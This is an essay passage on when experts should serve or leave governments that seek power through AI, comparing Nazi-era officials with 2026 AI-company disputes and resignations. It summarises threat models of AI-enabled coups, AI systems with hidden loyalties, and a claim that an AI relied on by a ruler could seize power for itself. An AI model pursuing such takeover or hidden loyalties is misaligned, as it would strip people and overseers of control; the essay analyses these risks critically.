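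Thomson also showed that constant dissent can be harmless to a government. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, expressed doubts about the war, his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time as they escalated it. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the opposing view a fair hearing. Thomson's own superior called Thomson his "favorite dove". Ball's case is a problem for Luban, because Ball did keep resisting. Thomson allowed that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner, but nobody can test that.

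The White House also used its doubters to reassure the public, since they could talk to critics more persuasively than believers could. One doubter, a colleague of Thomson's, spent three quarters of his working time on public relations for the war. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

### A small good and a diffuse harm

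The hardest case is an official who can definitely help a few people but whose support for the regime, though real, cannot be traced to any particular victim. Karel Frederiks came close to this when he protected several hundred Jews at Barneveld but continued to run the Dutch Interior Ministry while the Germans deported most of the country's other Jews.

Arendt would have told Frederiks to leave, because she thought this kind of untraceable support kept such regimes alive. Luban's conditions give a less definite answer. Frederiks had little room to protect Jews in general after early 1942, which is a reason to leave, but protecting the people at Barneveld was a concrete good. Lepora and Goodin would first ask whether his presence at the ministry contributed to the deportations. If it did, even a small contribution to so great a wrong could carry heavy blame, though staying might still have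 been the best choice. It would matter to Margalit that Frederiks was saving people from death rather than protecting something like their pensions. Thomson's account suggests that an official with his own list of people to protect would be afraid to object to anything else.

Much of this disagreement arises because Luban considers the difference that one official makes, while Arendt considers what all the officials together make possible. Suppose a regime needs 1,000 officials to function and kills 100,000 people a year, and each official spares ten others. If one official leaves, ten more people die and nothing else changes, so each has a good reason to stay. But if all of them left, the killing would stop.

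The two ways of counting can give the same answer if one official's departure might lead the rest to leave. Leaving then saves more lives on average if the chance of that is greater than 1 in 10,000, which is the ten people lost by leaving divided by the 100,000 saved if the rest follow. Nobody could estimate that chance, so the calculation doesn't prove that an official should leave, but it does mean that a small, certain good is not enough to settle whether to stay.

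An official can't cancel this kind of support by resisting in secret, because the people he reassures don't know he is resisting. Luban gives the example of Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen, a conservative who loathed Hitler and later died in Dachau. The day after the July plot failed, Reck-Malleczewen wrote in his diary that men like Moltke had for years been "the cover" for the regime's crimes. Arendt quoted part of this entry with approval. Luban calls the judgment unjust, since Reck-Malleczewen almost certainly knew nothing of Moltke's legal work. But if such a well-informed opponent of the Nazis could mistake Moltke for a supporter, less attentive Germans could easily have done the same.

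## What the cases imply for experts serving governments that seek power through AI

In AI-enabled concentration of power, a leader or small group uses AI to gain or keep control without the cooperation of many people. Arendt wanted officials to withdraw partly because she thought no ruler can achieve anything without helpers. If AI systems could do the work of clerks, policemen and soldiers, a ruler would need far fewer helpers, and their withdrawal would weaken him much less.

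### Ruling without helpers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their people largely because they need them to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the military. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If it treats its soldiers' families and neighbours too badly, the soldiers may turn on it, and anyone who receives an order can question or refuse it. AI could weaken both limits, which may also make it appealing to governments. An AI official that stays under control does not build up a following or object out of conviction.

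Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe a drift that nobody plans. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a deliberate seizure of power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, as the July plotters found when officers stopped obeying the Valkyrie orders. The paper argues that a leader with capable enough AI could do without them. It warns about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI.

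AI would remove rulers' dependence on people, which has sometimes restrained them. Most officials and soldiers in Nazi Germany cooperated, but in Norway Quisling's dependence on teachers limited him. Laval could interrupt the deportations from France because Germany needed his police, and an automated force would have left him much less to bargain with. Similarly, a hundred lawyers who could cripple a ministry by resigning together would lose that power if software could do their work.

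A ruler who replaced people with AI would depend on the AI, though, and that might make him less secure. In an online discussion of the coup argument, one participant wrote that people who use AI to take power will "have to trust the AI" and cannot easily use humans to control it, so the AI could seize power for itself. The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues more broadly in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI is escaping legal control everywhere and that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable to this process" as democracies.

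These are good reasons for a would-be dictator to be cautious. But Veitch's argument implies that all states face the same danger, so it does not show that AI weakens dictators in particular. A ruler may also fear his generals more than he fears AI. Even if he lost control of the AI, the people he governed would not necessarily be freer.

### Refusals and departures in 2026

For now, governments that want advanced AI depend on a few companies and their researchers. In 2026, some of them refused the American military's terms, and some researchers resigned over those terms. These disputes are evidence about what happens after a refusal or resignation, whatever one thinks of the government involved.

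Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop AI for the US Defense Department. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

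OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. So Anthropic's refusal deprived the department of one supplier, but it could still get AI from the others.

The Pentagon argued that private companies should not constrain military action. The Justice Department added that Anthropic's restrictions risked disabling military systems during operations (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). This is a serious argument in a democracy, where voters choose the government but not a company's managers. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but that the wider penalties were illegal retaliation for criticism (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). The government planned to appeal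 (Stanciuc, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*, 2026).

OpenAI chose to serve and negotiate. On 2 March 2026, it updated *Our agreement with the Department of War* to announce that it had added wording to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI presented this as the result of cooperation, while Futurism's *Top OpenAI Executive Quits in Protest* attributes it to a public backlash. Both probably helped. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned later that month and said the announcement had been "rushed without the guardrails defined". Because she resigned after the wording was added, her departure cannot explain the change.

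Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent a similar deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how he lobbied executives and joined more than 600 employees in asking the chief executive to refuse classified work. Google signed in April, and Turner left.

Two more researchers resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that one of them, Sofia Liguori, had worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She could have said, with far better reason than Speer, that she was only a technician, but she left because of what the rest of the company was doing.

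### After the builder has gone

When an official resigns, the government loses his labour but keeps any system he has built. Lentz asked to leave his post in 1943, after his register had done most of its harm. The harm from what an official leaves behind was hard to estimate in Schlegelberger's case, but it could easily be the largest part of the harm done by someone who builds an AI system.

The timing of a refusal therefore matters even more than it did for Schacht. An AI expert has most influence while the government still needs him to make the system work. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent months considering whether its staff would accept military use of ChatGPT. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff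 protests, and they worried it might back out again.

Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers left, but might listen to ten people who were hard to replace, or even one. His main hope was Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean backed Anthropic in court, but Google signed its deal anyway. Turner suspects that Dean never threatened to leave, but did not disclose what the two discussed. Dean left that August, and no public information connects this to the contract. Turner's theory about hard-to-replace staff is plausible but untested.

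Experts may also have less freedom to object quietly. Moltke recorded his opposition in letters to his wife for years, and a government that could search everyone's messages automatically would probably have found them. Even without such a system, Google staff felt watched and feared for their careers, according to a complaint by Liguori in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a summary of a BBC report. Google replied that employees had safe ways to raise concerns and that it prohibited retaliation.

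Secrecy can also keep an expert from learning about uses of his work that he might object to. Andreas Kirsch, the other researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI. An expert in that position might escape conviction, as Schacht did, but he could not show that he had restrained anyone.

A safeguard that an expert builds into a system might outlast his influence. López Rodó's law on administrative procedure remained in force for many years after Franco's death. An AI designer can train a system to refuse certain orders, and every copy will then refuse them, which no official of the 1940s could arrange. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build AI that will not help anyone stage a coup.

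But whoever controls the system can also remove the refusals from every copy at once, whereas Kitterman's 85 refusers had to be persuaded or replaced one by one. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released by the US government, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and the final contract omits the phrase. Even as a draft, the document shows that a customer can request obedience as a technical feature.

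Companies can withdraw written promises too. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in February 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google's 2026 contract states that the military should not use the company's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot veto lawful government uses, according to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (2026).

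Safeguards can also fail while formally in place. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government AI systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a surveillance platform in China. They found largely symbolic safeguards and users who did not follow the rules for human oversight, in both democracies and autocracies. They relied on public information about secretive systems, so they may have missed safeguards that worked. Still, an expert who requires police officers to approve each of a system's recommendations has achieved little if the officers approve them all without reading them.

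### Reasons to serve

An expert inside a government or company can see things that outsiders cannot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may at first use their most advanced systems only internally, which could let them accumulate power undetected. If everyone with scruples leaves, there may be nobody left who would recognise the danger or want to report it.

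Experts can also influence design and decide who gets access. Military contracts obtained by The Intercept (2026) show that the Pentagon expects AI companies to help shape how it uses their technology. An expert involved in this work might persuade the Pentagon to keep a record of every search or to limit which officials can search for a named person. Such dull details could matter more than a public statement of principles. Turner also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

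A worse replacement is also a real risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the government the same day the government cut off Anthropic, which shows how fast a competitor can step in, though not that OpenAI cared less about the risks.

Turner answers such arguments by asking what the people who stayed have achieved. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has defended having a seat at the table, yet Turner says that employees with ethical concerns won no binding limits in Google's contract. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Turner had just lost this argument and is not a neutral witness, but he is right to ask for results. An expert who has been inside for a year should be able to name at least one decision they changed.

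### Where the comparison with Nazi Germany fails

Anthropic was able to sue the government and win. A judge temporarily blocked the penalties within a month and ruled against them after six months. Kreyssig had no independent court to turn to when he reported Bouhler for murder. The government's treatment could still have seriously harmed Anthropic in the meantime, but an expert in a country with working courts has more ways to resist than staying in the job silently or leaving.

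Leaving is also much safer for AI experts than it was for these officials. The researchers who left Google and OpenAI risked money and careers, but none faced a concentration camp. Experts who stay therefore have less excuse for doing something they think is seriously wrong, and they can't claim much credit for courage just for staying.

In other respects, the comparison is unfair to people who serve. Weizsäcker knew that the regime was killing Jews when he approved a deportation. An AI expert usually has to guess what a government will do with a system years later. The system may have good uses, and voters may be able to remove the government. Turner himself wanted Google to remain free to work on missile defence. Someone who treats every government he dislikes as the Third Reich will refuse useful and lawful work, and may leave decisions about it to people with worse judgment.

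Thomson's colleagues in Washington, who kept quiet in the hope of being useful later, are often a closer comparison.

### A hypothetical post

Suppose a government asks an expert to oversee a system that will combine tax, travel and phone records and give the police a list of people to question. Ministers say it will catch terrorists. The expert suspects that they also want to watch the opposition and may later connect the system to armed drones.

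She is very good at her job, so the system will be ready in 18 months with her and 30 months without her. Without safeguards, it would lead the police to question 1,000 innocent people a month. Her safeguards would reduce this to 400. During the first year after launch, the system harms 4,800 people who would not have been affected if she had refused the job. After that, her safeguards spare 600 people a month, so it takes another eight months to make up for the early launch:

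| Time her safeguards last after launch | Result of her taking the job |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 8,400 more people harmed |
| 12 months | 4,800 more people harmed |
| 20 months | No difference |
| 36 months | 9,600 fewer people harmed |

She can't know these numbers in advance, but they show that her ability counts against taking the job. If many other people could build the system as quickly, her work would not make it arrive sooner, and her safeguards would do good from the first day. So the replacement argument is strongest for an expert who is easy to replace, but that expert also has the least power to insist on safeguards.

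Before accepting a post, an expert should write down what she will not do, in terms more exact than the Dutch instructions of 1937, so that someone else can check whether the limits are kept. She could insist that the system never use religion or party membership to select people, that a named officer justify each decision to question someone, and that a court receive a record of every search.

Turner's 25-page proposal to Google is a useful model. It would have set up a review body with seven seats, two of them for the division that sold cloud services. Management could have overruled the body, but would have had to tell Google's AI staff in a yearly report. Google's policy staff never gave Turner an assessment of the proposal. An expert who proposes terms like these to a government will at least learn before building anything if it rejects them.

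An expert who disagrees should object in writing and give legal reasons, which Weizsäcker failed to do over the deportation from France. If the work is secret, her superior could bury the objection, so she should arrange beforehand to send copies to a judge or parliamentary committee with the right security clearance. She should also check whether anyone acts on her objections, or she may become a tame dissenter like George Ball.

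An expert should find out who else would refuse to cross the same limits, especially among the engineers who will maintain the system. Turner arranged for several senior employees to support Dean if he confronted the chief executive, but their promises depended on Dean acting first. The Leiden professors had a similar problem. It would be better for her group to agree in advance on what each member will do.

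Every six months she should go through her limits with someone who does not work for the government. The two of them should ask which limits the government has broken, which of her objections changed anything and how long it would take to replace her. At the start, losing her would delay the system by a year. Once other engineers understand it and AI tools can help them maintain it, losing her might delay it by only two months, and her threat to resign would carry a sixth of the weight. So if the government breaks a serious limit early on, she should use her influence then rather than save it for a more important issue later.

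**An expert should be able to leave in a way that others would notice.** Beck resigned in secret, so his resignation could not warn anyone. An AI expert may find it just as hard to speak. Liguori said that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Before she starts, the expert should negotiate the right to tell a parliamentary committee why she left. She should also name colleagues who can confirm her account.

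She must also consider what happens to the system after she leaves. She should not build a secret switch to disable it, because that would give one unelected person control over the police, and someone else might find the switch. She could ask for a law under which permission to run the system expires every year unless parliament renews it. But such a law would protect people only while parliament is still free to let the permission expire.
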